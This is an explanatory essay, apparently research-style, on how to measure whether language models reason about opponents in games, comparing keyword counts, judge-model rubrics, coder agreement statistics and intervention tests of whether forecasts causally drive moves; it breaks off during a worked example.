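# Measuring whether language models reason about their opponents: keyword counts and tests of causal use

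## What it means to reason about an opponent

Opponent modelling means predicting what another player will do, or inferring what they want or believe, and using that to choose a move. For example, a poker player who notices that a rival rarely bluffs might fold to that rival's big bets. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now play many games, and researchers would like to know whether they model their opponents too. The models often mention the opponent when they explain their moves. These mentions are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether they have anything to do with how the model chose its move.

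*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the older research, traces the term "opponent" to early work on competitive games such as chess, though researchers also use it when the other player is a partner. The survey defines a model broadly, as a function that takes in some of the interaction so far and predicts the other player's next action, goal, or general type, such as "aggressive". The function can be very simple. In "fictitious play", an idea from 1951, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each action as often as before. If an opponent has gone left nine times in ten, the player predicts a 90% chance of left.

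### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in and produces text, so a program has to connect it to the game. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes a typical one. In Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker, the prompt states which player the model is, that it holds a Jack, that there has been one check so far, how many chips are in the pot, and that it may now check or bet. The model is instructed to reply with two fields, "reasoning" and "action". The program reads the action, checks that it is legal, plays it and sends out the next position. In a repeated game, the program also includes the earlier rounds in each new prompt.

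A rationale is the text a model writes to explain or work out a move, whether that is one sentence in a "reasoning" field or a long reasoning trace. Models produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so a rationale can influence the move only if it comes before it. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues ask for the reasoning first to keep the model from making up a reason afterwards, but this order doesn't guarantee that the rationale influences the move.

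Many rationales are available to study. *Game Arena* (2026), a project on the competition platform Kaggle, has public logs of every turn, with a snapshot of the game, the action and any explanation the model gave.

### Best responses

A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action or strategy of the opponent. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard example, the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other player's.

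| | Other picks football | Other picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **You pick ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Your best response is to match the other player's choice. If you are unsure what they will choose, you need a probability. Let *p* be the chance that the other player picks football. Your average payoff is 10*p* from football and 7(1 − *p*) from ballet, so football is better whenever *p* is above 7/17, or about 0.41. Forecasts of 45% and 95% therefore lead to the same move, so a forecast can be far off without lowering your payoff.

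The choice of where to spend the evening is an opponent-sensitive decision, meaning that the best move depends on what you expect the opponent to do. Many decisions in games don't depend on the opponent in this way. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, print a sample prompt in which action A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9. B is better either way, so playing it doesn't show whether the model thought about its opponent. Such cases are common. If a researcher draws a player's four payoffs independently at random, there is a 50% chance that one action is better whatever the opponent does.

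### Three claims that come apart

Suppose a model writes "I expect my opponent to go left, so I go left", and goes left. It is tempting to conclude three things at once:

- The rationale mentions the opponent. A mention is just the appearance of words about the opponent, whatever their effect on the move.
- The model can forecast the opponent. A forecast is the model's prediction of the opponent's next action or type, either volunteered or given when someone asks.
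- The forecast, or at least the information about the opponent, changes the move.

An invented example shows how each can hold without the others. In each round, two players pick left or right, and the model scores a point if it picks the same side as its opponent. The opponent never switches sides, and ten rounds have been played. Three imaginary models each play this game.

| | Rationale | Forecast, when asked | Move if the opponent always goes left | Move if the opponent always goes right |
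|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talker** | "I must think about what my opponent will do." | "Could be either." | Left | Left |
| **Predictor** | "Left is a sound choice." | Correct both times | Left | Left |
| **Switcher** | "I keep the side that scores and switch when it fails." | "Could be either." | Left | Right |

Talker mentions the opponent but neither predicts its moves nor responds to them. Predictor correctly predicts the opponent's next move but plays left regardless. Switcher neither mentions the opponent nor predicts its moves, but its own move depends on how the opponent has played, because the opponent's play determines which side scores. Against the opponent who always goes left, all three play left and get full marks, so the score does not distinguish them either.

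Researchers disagree about whether a player like Switcher models its opponent. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) focuses on "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others, as distinct from "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict them. It holds that adapting well requires no explicit model of the other player. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) also defines the capacity by behaviour, but requires that behaviour to be consistent with holding a model of the other player, updating it and using it to decide. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) is stricter. Because a player can do well by exploiting patterns in its rewards, the paper also requires accurate predictions, in games where a player who tracks beliefs would move differently from one who merely reacts. Switcher does not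 meet the definition at the head of this section, since it forms no expectation. It does use information about the opponent, and that finding is worth keeping separate.

Real models have behaved much like the imaginary ones. Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always repeated the same action. When asked in a separate prompt what the opponent would do next, six older models, from the 2023 Llama 2 family, were right 92% to 97% of the time. Yet their play fell 0.86 to 1.02 points a round short of the best possible, about the same as picking at random, which falls 1.0 short. If they had played the best response to their own forecasts, they would have fallen short by 0.12 or less. Random play would be defensible against an opponent that might exploit a pattern, because an even mix of the three actions is the equilibrium strategy, which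 no opponent can exploit. But this opponent was not trying to exploit anyone, so that caution lost nearly a point a round.

Akata and colleagues found the same split in GPT-4 when it played the Battle of the Sexes with a partner that alternated between the two options. From round 5 on, GPT-4 could predict the alternation correctly, but it kept choosing its own preferred option. When the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing, it began to alternate too. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and treats it as a general problem.

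A newer reasoning model in the study by Riemer and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern, playing much better than it predicted. It lost only 0.07 points a round against the single-action opponents, although its stated forecasts were right just 64% of the time. If it had followed those forecasts, it would have lost 0.54 points a round. Perhaps it reacted to the history without any forecast, as Switcher does. Or perhaps it formed a good forecast while working out its move and a worse one when asked separately, in which case the elicited forecast was a poor guide to what went into the decision. We cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. The skill was also not very general, since the same model lost 0.91 points a round at the same game against an opponent that reacted to its moves.

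### From the history to the move

If a model does reason about its opponent in the full sense, its decision should run through a sequence of steps. Xie and colleagues, who built a hide-and-seek game to test this, write the sequence as a chain:

history → forecast → best response → move

The history contains both players' past actions and points. The model uses it to estimate how likely each of the opponent's actions is. That estimate and the payoffs determine the best response, which the model may or may not play. The result becomes part of the history for the next round. Xie and colleagues offer this chain as a way to organise measurements, and do not claim that a model must compute these steps in this order, or at all.

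The rationale may carry the forecast from one step of the chain to the next, or it may be commentary that plays no part in the chain. This is a problem for word counts, because a mention rate (the share of rationales with at least one word from a chosen list) is calculated from text that might not have contributed to the process.

Other tests examine particular links in the chain. Comparing the rationale with the position, or the forecast with the opponent's actual next move, checks the step from history to forecast. Comparing the forecast with the model's own move checks whether the two agree, but they could agree by luck or habit. Changing the opponent and watching the model's move tests the whole chain without showing the steps in between, so Switcher passes. Editing the rationale, for instance by reversing a written forecast, tests whether the move depends on the text.

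Researchers with access to a model's internal state can look for a forecast that the model never wrote down. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that in most of the games it covers, models whose internal state correctly identified the opponent were more likely to reach the best action. This correlation doesn't establish that the internal forecast drives the move. To test that, researchers have to alter the forecast and check whether the move changes.

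The links can fail one at a time. Sobotka and colleagues decoded the models' beliefs about the opponent from their internal states, and found that the best response to those beliefs would have scored higher than the models' own play in about 95% of games. The models seem to have had a forecast but failed to use it to choose a good move. Two details weaken that interpretation. The prompt told the models to answer with a single letter, which left no room for a rationale in the reply. And in a game like the one in the sample prompt, playing A is a mistake whatever the model believes about its opponent, so a poor score there is not evidence that the model ignored its opponent in particular.

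### What "causal use" means

A driver says she slowed down because of a police car. We can check this by imagining the same road at the same hour without the police car. If she would have slowed down anyway, perhaps for the bend, the police car was not the reason, even if she sincerely says it was.

A model makes causal use of its information or expectation about an opponent if changing that information or expectation would have changed the move or made it less likely. We can usually only imagine the changed case for a person, but we can test it for a model by replaying the same position with that one thing changed. Such a deliberate change, with everything else held fixed, is called an intervention. Because models choose their words partly at random, we have to compare rates over many replays. If a model goes left in 90 of 100 replays when the history shows an opponent who plays left, and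 in 40 of 100 when it shows one who plays right, the history affects the move.

The result of a test also depends on which input is changed. Switcher responds to a new history but would ignore a forecast written into its prompt. Causal use does not imply skill. A model that reliably runs to the wrong side whenever it expects its opponent on the left is still using its forecast. An unchanged move proves little if the best move never depended on the opponent, or if the change was too small to matter. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, lowering the forecast probability that the opponent chooses football from 95% to 60% should not change a perfectly rational player's move.

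### Why a reader of rationales should care

Faithfulness, unlike causal use, is a property of the text rather than the decision. It is the degree to which a rationale reports what actually produced the move. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argued that readers cannot judge faithfulness from the explanation itself, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also recommended asking how faithful explanations are and in which cases, rather than whether they are faithful, because every explanation simplifies and so someone can always find a counterexample. There is still no direct measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes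 a range of proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

As a proxy for faithfulness, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Other models saw a question and the first model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicted its answer to a slightly different question. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, so they do carry information. But for between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when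 the sexes were swapped.

None of those tasks was a game, so the percentages may not carry over to games, but the mistake does. Anyone who believes Talker's rationale will expect it to go right against an opponent who goes right, and will be wrong when the opponent is new, which is when a prediction is needed. Supervisors can be misled in the same way if they search a negotiating agent's rationales for signs that it adjusts its offers to whoever seems easiest to exploit. A word search would flag an agent like Talker, which treats everyone alike, and miss one like Switcher, whose rationale accurately describes its own rule without mentioning the other side.

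## How a keyword count is made

To count mentions, a researcher has a model explain each move and saves the explanations. The researcher then decides which kinds of reasoning to look for, lists words for each kind, searches the explanations for those words and counts the matches. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues did this with Game Reasoning Arena in August 2025 and printed their word lists, so their study is a good example.

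### Collecting the rationales

The wording of the prompt can affect the count. According to the *Prompting System* page of its documentation, Game Reasoning Arena adds this instruction to each prompt: "First, think through the game strategy and explain your reasoning." "Strategy" is also one of the words the project uses to detect "rule-based" reasoning, so a model that repeats it ("My strategy is to take the centre") can be counted as rule-based however it chose the move. A prompt that contains "your opponent" could inflate the opponent count in the same way, so mention rates are hard to compare if the prompts differ.

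According to Game Reasoning Arena's *Reasoning Traces Analysis*, the program saves the game, turn, board, action and rationale for each move. Saving the board lets someone check later whether the rationale fits the position.

Software can damage a rationale before anyone counts its keywords, and a chart of percentages wouldn't reveal the fault, so it is also worth reading some raw replies. The project's documentation gives a search pattern that saves only the text between one single quotation mark and the next. If a rationale began "I'll take the center", the pattern would stop at the apostrophe and save only "I". The project's sample logs contain apostrophes, so the code that produced them presumably works differently.

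### Categories and word lists

The researcher must next decide what belongs in each category, which is hard for opponent modelling. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) collected nearly 32,000 short rationales from models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Two models labelled a tenth of the rationales. They agreed 86.6% of the time on whether a rationale modelled the opponent, and their disagreements followed a pattern. Google's Gemini counted a rationale only if it made an explicit guess about the opponent's strategy or type. Anthropic's model counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as "they cooperated, so I will too". Both readings are sensible, and the instructions did not specify which to use.

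A word list determines what is counted, though not always as its author intended. These are the lists Cipolina-Kun and colleagues printed. They call the words "representative", so their program may also search for others.

| Category | Words |
|---|---|
| Positional | "center column", "center square", "corner", "edge" |
| Opponent modelling | "opponent", "they are trying", "their strategy", "their move" |
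| Blocking | "block", "prevent", "stop opponent", "avoid opponent", "counter" |
| Winning logic | "win", "winning move", "connect", "fork", "threat", "chance of winning" |
| Heuristic-based | "best move", "most likely", "advantageous", "better chance" |
| Rule-based | "according to", "rule", "strategy" |
| Random or unjustified | "random", "guess" |

The opponent list is looser than either model's reading, because any text containing the word "opponent" matches, even if it makes no prediction and doesn't refer to past moves. Blocking has its own category, although a player who blocks is usually responding to something the opponent might do.

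Researchers can also build a list from data. *TrigReason* (2026) does this for words that signal hesitation in a model's reasoning. A model first picked out the hesitant steps in 960 reasoning traces. The researchers then found the most common word sequences in those steps and pruned the list by hand. A list made this way suits the models that wrote the traces but may suit others less well.

The breadth of the word list greatly affects what a keyword count measures. Two recent projects count signs of "reflection", meaning that a model rechecks its own work. *CODA* (2026) uses 17 terms, among them "recheck", "rethink" and "wait". *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) includes "but" and "however", which turn up in almost any long piece of reasoning, so its count measures something rather different.

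### From matches to a rate

If *k* out of *N* rationales match the list, then

mention rate = *k* / *N*

A rationale adds one to *k* whether it uses the word "opponent" once or six times. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) applies this formula to self-checking by reporting the share of 500 responses from a model that contain at least one phrase such as "hold on".

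The documentation's sample reply for Kuhn poker shows how matching works. The invented reply, for a player holding a Jack, includes "My opponent checked" and a prediction that betting will "win the showdown". The word "opponent" puts the reply under opponent modelling, and "win" puts it under winning logic. The reply also describes the Jack as the highest card in the game, when it is the lowest, but keyword matching doesn't detect this error.

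The last step is to total the labels for each game, turn and model. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues grouped turns into bins to see how the mix of labels changed during a game.

### What the count found

In tic-tac-toe, the keyword count classified the reasoning of a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as 50% blocking, 25% winning logic and 25% opponent modelling. The share that concerns the opponent is 25%, or 75% if blocking is included.

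Cipolina-Kun and colleagues do not state how many rationales these percentages are based on. Four would be enough to produce them, and one match in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The Game Reasoning Arena leaderboard appears to list 15 games in total for this model, though these may not be the games in the paper. A tic-tac-toe player makes at most five moves per game, so 15 games would give at most 75 rationales. With 75 rationales, the margin of error on the 25% would be about 10 percentage points either way, and wider if rationales from the same game resemble each other.

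The mix of reasoning changed as games went on. In tic-tac-toe, one 8-billion-parameter model moved from winning logic to opponent modelling, and another moved from opponent modelling to positional reasoning. Both ended their games with only blocking. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues take this as evidence that models adapt their reasoning within a game. They may be right, but we should expect blocking words to come late anyway, because there is nothing to block until the opponent has two marks on the board.

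Differences between games are harder to establish. The larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, tended to use positional words in Connect Four, as one might expect in a game about lining up four pieces. For matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, the paper reports "rule-based regularity" in one analysis and strong opponent modelling in another. The first analysis uses normalised frequencies and the second uses plain percentages, so the two findings may be compatible, but they give different impressions of the model when read separately.

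Cipolina-Kun and colleagues' broadest conclusion is that larger models tend to show a richer and more balanced mix of reasoning, while smaller ones rely on fewer categories. When they announced the project, they went further, writing that the 70-billion-parameter models adapt to the context while the 8-billion ones often commit early to one strategy. Their published breakdowns compare a single large model with a few small ones, all from the Llama 3 family, so they are weak evidence about size in general. The keyword count also left more of the small models' text uncategorised, which could mean that these models reasoned less clearly or only that they used words missing from the lists.

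These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They had another model, which was not shown the move, extract statements about the opponent from the reasoning instead of using a word list.

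### Measuring variety with entropy

To put a number on how varied a model's reasoning is, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues use Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread. Game Reasoning Arena's *Analysis & Evaluation* gives the formula:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of rationales in category *i*, and the result is in bits. For the 50/25/25 split, the logarithms of the three shares are −1, −2 and −2, so

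*H* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

*H* ranges from 0, if every rationale falls into one category, to about 2.8 bits, if the rationales are spread evenly over all seven. The documentation calls scores below 1.5 "focused" and scores from 1.5 to 2.5 moderately diverse, so this model is exactly on the border between the two.

Entropy depends only on the proportions of the categories, so a model whose rationales were 50% random, 25% positional and 25% rule-based would also score 1.5 without mentioning its opponent. It also depends on the number of rationales. One rationale always has an entropy of 0, and four can never exceed 2 bits. This matters for the turn-by-turn results, because fewer games reach the later turns. In tic-tac-toe, the entropy of Llama 3 8B peaked and then fell to almost zero, while the other models stayed near zero throughout. The fall could mean that the model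 converged on blocking, or there may have been few rationales left to vary. Llama 3 8B was also the most varied model in this comparison despite being small, which is slightly awkward for the conclusion about size.

### Choices that change the number

A keyword count can match strings of letters or whole words. A search for the letters "block" also finds "blocks" and "blocking", which is usually what the researcher wants. But a search for "win" also finds "following", and a search for "edge" finds "knowledge". Searching for whole words avoids these false matches but misses "blocks" unless someone adds it to the list. A sensible compromise is to group the variants of each word before counting, as *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) does after standardizing capitals, punctuation and spaces.

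Phrases are even less reliable. For example, "stop opponent" does not match "stop my opponent". The documentation illustrates opponent modelling with the sentence "Based on their previous moves, they prefer corner positions". None of the four printed opponent entries matches this sentence, but the positional keyword "corner" does, so the printed lists would label it positional. The documentation advises users to check the labels by hand.

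The shares in a pie chart add up to 100%, so either each rationale gets a single label or the chart shows shares of labels, not of rationales. With single labels, the order in which the program checks the categories matters because the keyword lists overlap. For example, any text that contains "stop opponent" also contains "opponent". If the program checks for opponent modelling first, "stop opponent" can never produce a blocking label. If it checks for blocking first, mentions of the opponent in rationales labelled as blocking aren't counted. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues do not state which order they used. The small model's 25% for opponent modelling could therefore reflect a mention rate anywhere from 25% to 100%, since all of the blocking and winning rationales might mention the opponent too.

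Mentions can be counted per move or per hundred words. The per-move rate depends on length, because longer rationales have more chances to include a listed word. Suppose each word independently has a 1% chance of being on the list. A 20-word rationale then has an 18% chance of containing at least one listed word (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a 200-word rationale has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A model that writes long rationales will therefore have a much higher per-move rate than one that writes short rationales, even if both refer to the opponent equally often per word.

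*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) avoids this by counting keywords per hundred words, but a single repetitive rationale can then dominate the result. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait" in solutions to maths problems and found one solution that used it 36 times. It reported rates per 1,000 tokens (the word-sized pieces in which models write) and checked that rates per response and per word ranked the models in the same order. It also estimated margins of error for some of its measures by resampling whole problems, because words within one response are not independent. For games, the equivalent would be to resample whole games.

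The mention rate depends on whether rationales that match no keyword list stay in the total. If 30 of 100 rationales mention the opponent and 40 match no list, the rate is 30% with the unmatched rationales included and 50% without them. Bogdanov and colleagues had a model sort the rationales of agents that took a small early reward. They dropped 245 of the 14,025 rationales because these fitted no category, but that is under 2% and hardly affects the results. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues kept an "uncategorised" share, which was large in some of their games. Leaving it out would have raised the other shares in those games considerably.

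### Five rationales under two rules

Here are five invented rationales from tic-tac-toe, with the listed words that each one contains. Both rules below accept variants such as "corners".

| | Rationale | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The center square gives me the most options." | center square |
| 2 | "I must block my opponent's column." | block, opponent |
| 3 | "My opponent likes corners, so I take one." | opponent, corner |
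| 4 | "I need to prevent my opponent from winning." | prevent, opponent, win |
| 5 | "They will go for the diagonal next." | none |

Under the first rule, a rationale can have several labels, and every rationale counts toward the total. Rationales 2, 3 and 4 contain "opponent", so the rate for opponent modelling is 3/5, or 60%.

The second rule allows one label per rationale, checks for blocking before opponent modelling, and drops unmatched text. Rationales 2 and 4 now count as blocking, and rationale 5 is dropped. Of the four that remain, only rationale 3 counts as opponent modelling, so the rate is 25%.

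Both rules are defensible, and both were applied to the same text. A reader who saw the two figures in different papers might well conclude that one model reasoned about its opponent more than twice as much as the other did. Neither rule counts rationale 5, the only one that predicts a particular move.

### What speaks for the method

The most obvious advantage of keyword counts is that they take little computation. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* used models to label a tenth of its 32,000 rationales, whereas a laptop could search all of them for a list of words in seconds.

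A count is also repeatable, because the same list and matching rule always give the same number when applied to the same logs. Models used as judges can give different answers from one run to the next, and they also make errors. Kou and colleagues found that a judge model's labels could show the opposite trends from human labels.

Keyword rules are also easy to inspect. Game Reasoning Arena published both its prompt and its keyword lists, so anyone can see that "strategy" appears in the prompt and on one of the lists. A judge model's bias toward the same word would be much harder to detect.

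Researchers can count keywords in games that have already been played. Game Reasoning Arena's documentation includes a short database query that retrieves every saved rationale, and its analysis program can narrow the results to one game or one family of models. A researcher who thinks "they will" belongs on the opponent list can add it and quickly recount all the old games.

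## How often the label itself is wrong

Adding "they will" to the opponent list changes the count, but someone has to read the rationales to find out whether the new count is more accurate. A word list is a classifier that sorts rationales into those that model the opponent and those that don't. Its errors are false positives, which contain a listed word but don't model the opponent, and false negatives, which model the opponent without using a listed word.

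Both errors concern only the text of the rationale, so a rationale with a detailed forecast belongs in the opponent-modelling category even if the forecast had no effect on the move.

### Matches without opponent modelling

"I don't need to worry about my opponent here" matches the opponent list, although the writer is dismissing the opponent. Negation like this is easy to spot, but a rule that ignores negated sentences could also discard real reasoning about the opponent. For example, "There is nothing to block" could come from a player who has just checked every line for threats.

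A keyword list that works well in poker may do badly in Connect Four, because some words have a second meaning in a particular game. British players call the discs in Connect Four "counters", so "I drop my counter in column 4" matches "counter" on the list of blocking keywords that Cipolina-Kun and colleagues printed. Similarly, "I have a solid block of three" matches "block", and "I want to prevent a draw" matches "prevent".

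Rationales also repeat the prompt. "My opponent has played C, D, C" copies the history, and "I get 5 points if I defect and my opponent cooperates" copies the payoff table, but neither predicts what the opponent will do. Stock phrases have a similar effect. A model that opens every rationale with "Considering my opponent's options" has a mention rate of 100% from the first turn, before the opponent has moved.

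I know of no general error rate for game rationales, but work on image captions suggests how high it can be. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched collections of captions for words that suggest reasoning about space, time, number or negation. Their spatial search for "right of" also found "right of way". They read 100 matches for each kind of reasoning in each collection to estimate how many were genuine. Nearly all the spatial matches were genuine in COCO, but only about a third were in LAION.

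The check reversed a comparison between two models, Molmo and LLaVA-1.5. Words about time appeared in 2.9% of Molmo's training texts and 1.7% of LLaVA-1.5's. After the check, the estimates were 0.3% for Molmo and 0.6% for LLaVA-1.5.

### Opponent modelling without the words

Players often refer to the other side as "O", "Red" or "Player 1". A player who writes "O has two in the top row, so I take the third square" is describing a block in tic-tac-toe but uses none of the printed keywords. In poker, players may not refer to the other side at all. A player who writes "A King calls here and a Jack folds" is predicting what the opponent will do with each hand.

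*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, a Prisoner's Dilemma study by Payne and Alloui-Cros, quotes two short examples of opponent modelling. One is "they seem to be a TitForTat player", meaning one who copies the other player's last move. The other begins "since they have cooperated, I will". Neither example matches the printed list of opponents.

Adding "they" to the list would catch both, but it would also catch "corners are good because they open two lines". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which looked for signs that models recheck their own work, faced the same trade-off and chose a short list because words such as "wait" and "try again" had produced too many false positives. The short list could still miss rechecking that used none of its keywords.

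### Length and house style

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, give a real example of counts rising with length. They compared rationales from human experts and two language models, all estimating how AI would affect the risk from ransomware. They used a judge model instead of a word list to label each rationale for 11 patterns of reasoning, such as naming a technical limit or hedging.

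| | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 234 | 414 | 736 |
| Average rate of the 11 patterns | 16.9% | 25.7% | 43.3% |
| Rate of hedging | 65.8% | 30.6% | 94.8% |
| Rate of citing the panel's average or feedback | 0.6% | 50.0% | 46.0% |

The average rates rise with length. Dividing them by length reverses the order, giving about 7.2 points per 100 characters for the humans, 6.2 for Opus and 5.9 for GPT-5.1. This adjustment is crude because a pattern counts only once per rationale, however long the text is. It may also overcorrect, because a longer rationale can contain more reasoning as well as more words. Comparing rationales of similar length would be better, as would asking every model for the same length.

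Length can't explain the difference in hedging, because Opus wrote nearly twice as much as the humans and hedged less than half as often. The difference is in the habits of expression that a model brings to any task.

The habit is stronger in the last row, where Opus cited the feedback on the group's estimates in 50% of its rationales across both rounds. The panellists received this feedback between the rounds, so only second-round rationales could cite it, and Opus therefore did so nearly every time it could. The humans hardly ever cited the feedback, yet their estimates also moved closer together after it. As Lorenz and Fritz put it, "they just do not write it down". Better labelling would not detect the humans' use of the feedback, because it isn't in the text.

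When a model habitually uses one word, a long word list can also end up measuring little else. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used 17 terms to detect rechecking in the output of a DeepSeek-R1 model, and "wait" accounted for about 97% of the detections. A model that preferred "hold on" would score close to zero. Anyone who publishes a mention rate should report how much of it comes from each word. I expect "opponent" to account for most mentions in most games.

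### Two coders, two definitions

Counting errors requires a correct label to compare with, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as opponent modelling. The two models that labelled rationales for Payne and Alloui-Cros differed on this. Gemini, the strict coder, required an explicit guess about the opponent, while Claude 3 Haiku, the liberal coder, did not.

They labelled about 3,200 rationales for two things: whether the player considered how long the game might last, and whether it modelled the opponent.

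| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the game (explicit, implicit or none) | 84.0% | 0.75 |
| Opponent modelling (yes or no) | 86.6% | 0.60 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Opponent modelling has the higher agreement but the lower kappa, because both coders said yes most of the time. The strict coder said yes to 73.0% of rationales and the liberal one to 85.5%. If they had said yes at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 66.3%. They actually agreed on 86.6%, so kappa is (0.866 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663), or 0.60. The paper's methods section gives a single kappa of 0.79, which matches neither row, so the figures in the table are the ones to use.

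Payne and Alloui-Cros report that their two coders disagreed about opponent modelling in 424 rationales, or 13.4% of the total. After reading a sample of these, they attribute the disagreements to the coders' different definitions, one strict and one liberal. The totals support this explanation, because careless mistakes would have gone in both directions and nearly all the disagreements went in one. The liberal coder said yes 12.5 percentage points more often than the strict coder, which is possible only if the liberal coder said yes and the strict coder said no in about 97% of the disagreements.

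The 86.6% agreement between the coders therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels. Each coder may have applied its own definition almost perfectly, or both may have made the same mistakes, which agreement can't reveal. Payne and Alloui-Cros used only labels on which the coders agreed when they compared how often Gemini cooperated with and without opponent modelling. Dropping the disputed cases creates another problem because it leaves out most of the rationales that react to the opponent without describing it, which are arguably the most interesting ones.

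### Grading instead of matching

The main alternative to a word list is a judge model with a graded rubric, which can give these in-between cases their own level. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used one in a tournament with 12 models and 50 computer-generated betting games. The judge, a Gemini model, received the rules, the prompt, the player's full response and the chosen action, and scored the reasoning visible in the response, not the quality of the move. The scale for opponent modelling follows earlier coding schemes, including one for poker.

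| Score | What the reasoning does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the opponent |
| 1 | Mentions the opponent but treats it as fixed |
| 2 | Forms an explicit model of the opponent's likely action |
| 3 | Anticipates what the opponent will anticipate |

A search for "opponent" would group together rationales that score 1, 2 and 3. Only scores of 2 and 3 fit the definition of opponent modelling as forming an expectation and choosing based on it, so every rationale that scores 1 and contains the word is a false positive. A graded scale also lets readers who prefer a looser definition move the threshold without relabelling the rationales.

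If the scores measure opponent modelling well, we might expect them to be higher in games where the best action depends more on who the opponent is. Shadarevian and colleagues measured this dependence by simulation. Across 9,778 moves, the score rose by only 0.04 points for each standard deviation increase in dependence, and it fell by 0.07 points for each standard deviation increase in the size of the game. Perhaps players have more to think about besides the opponent in large games.

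There was also no sign that higher scores for opponent modelling went with better results. For each kind of reasoning, the researchers measured how much more an extra point on the rubric was worth in the third of games that most demanded that reasoning than in the third that least demanded it. The difference was 0.59 chips for reasoning about one's own cards and 0.69 for planning ahead, but 0.08 for opponent modelling, with a standard error of 0.21.

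This could mean that the judge measured opponent modelling badly, but there are other explanations. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn how an opponent played. Sophisticated reasoning about an opponent can also be wrong. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with a Jack most of the time. It then bluffed against a Llama model that called with a Queen every time, and lost six chips per bluff. I expect that reasoning would score well on the rubric despite the losses.

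Shadarevian and colleagues also had four judges from three model families score the same 869 traces. The judges ranked the players in almost the same order, and no judge's scores showed a link between opponent modelling and winnings, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge. This agreement doesn't show whether a careful human reader would give the same scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used a model judge to detect rechecking and found that it made mistakes, especially on long and complex responses.

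Cost is now a weaker reason to use word lists. Lorenz and Fritz paid $11.81 to have 1,862 rationales labelled, or about 0.6 cents each. At that price, labelling all 32,000 Prisoner's Dilemma rationales would cost about $200. Long reasoning traces and rulebooks would cost more, but for short rationales I would use a judge and keep the word list as a check.

### Checking the labels by hand

Researchers should test both word lists and judges by comparing their labels with those of people who have read the rationales. Before labeling starts, the researcher should write a definition that settles hard cases, such as "they cooperated, so I will too". Two people should then label the same sample independently, without seeing which model wrote each rationale or whether it matched the word list. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is low, the definition probably needs work, and there is little point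 in testing a word list against it yet.

The sample must include rationales that did not match any keyword. Kamath and colleagues read only matches, so they could estimate the false positives but could not find what the search had missed.

Suppose two models each write 1,000 rationales, and the same word list matches 62% of model A's and 50% of model B's. Model A likes the phrase "considering my opponent's options" and often says nothing more about the opponent. Model B usually calls its opponent "Red". If people could read everything, they would find this:

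| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales that match the list | 620 | 500 |
| Matches that model the opponent | 396 | 480 |
| Rationales that don't match | 380 | 500 |
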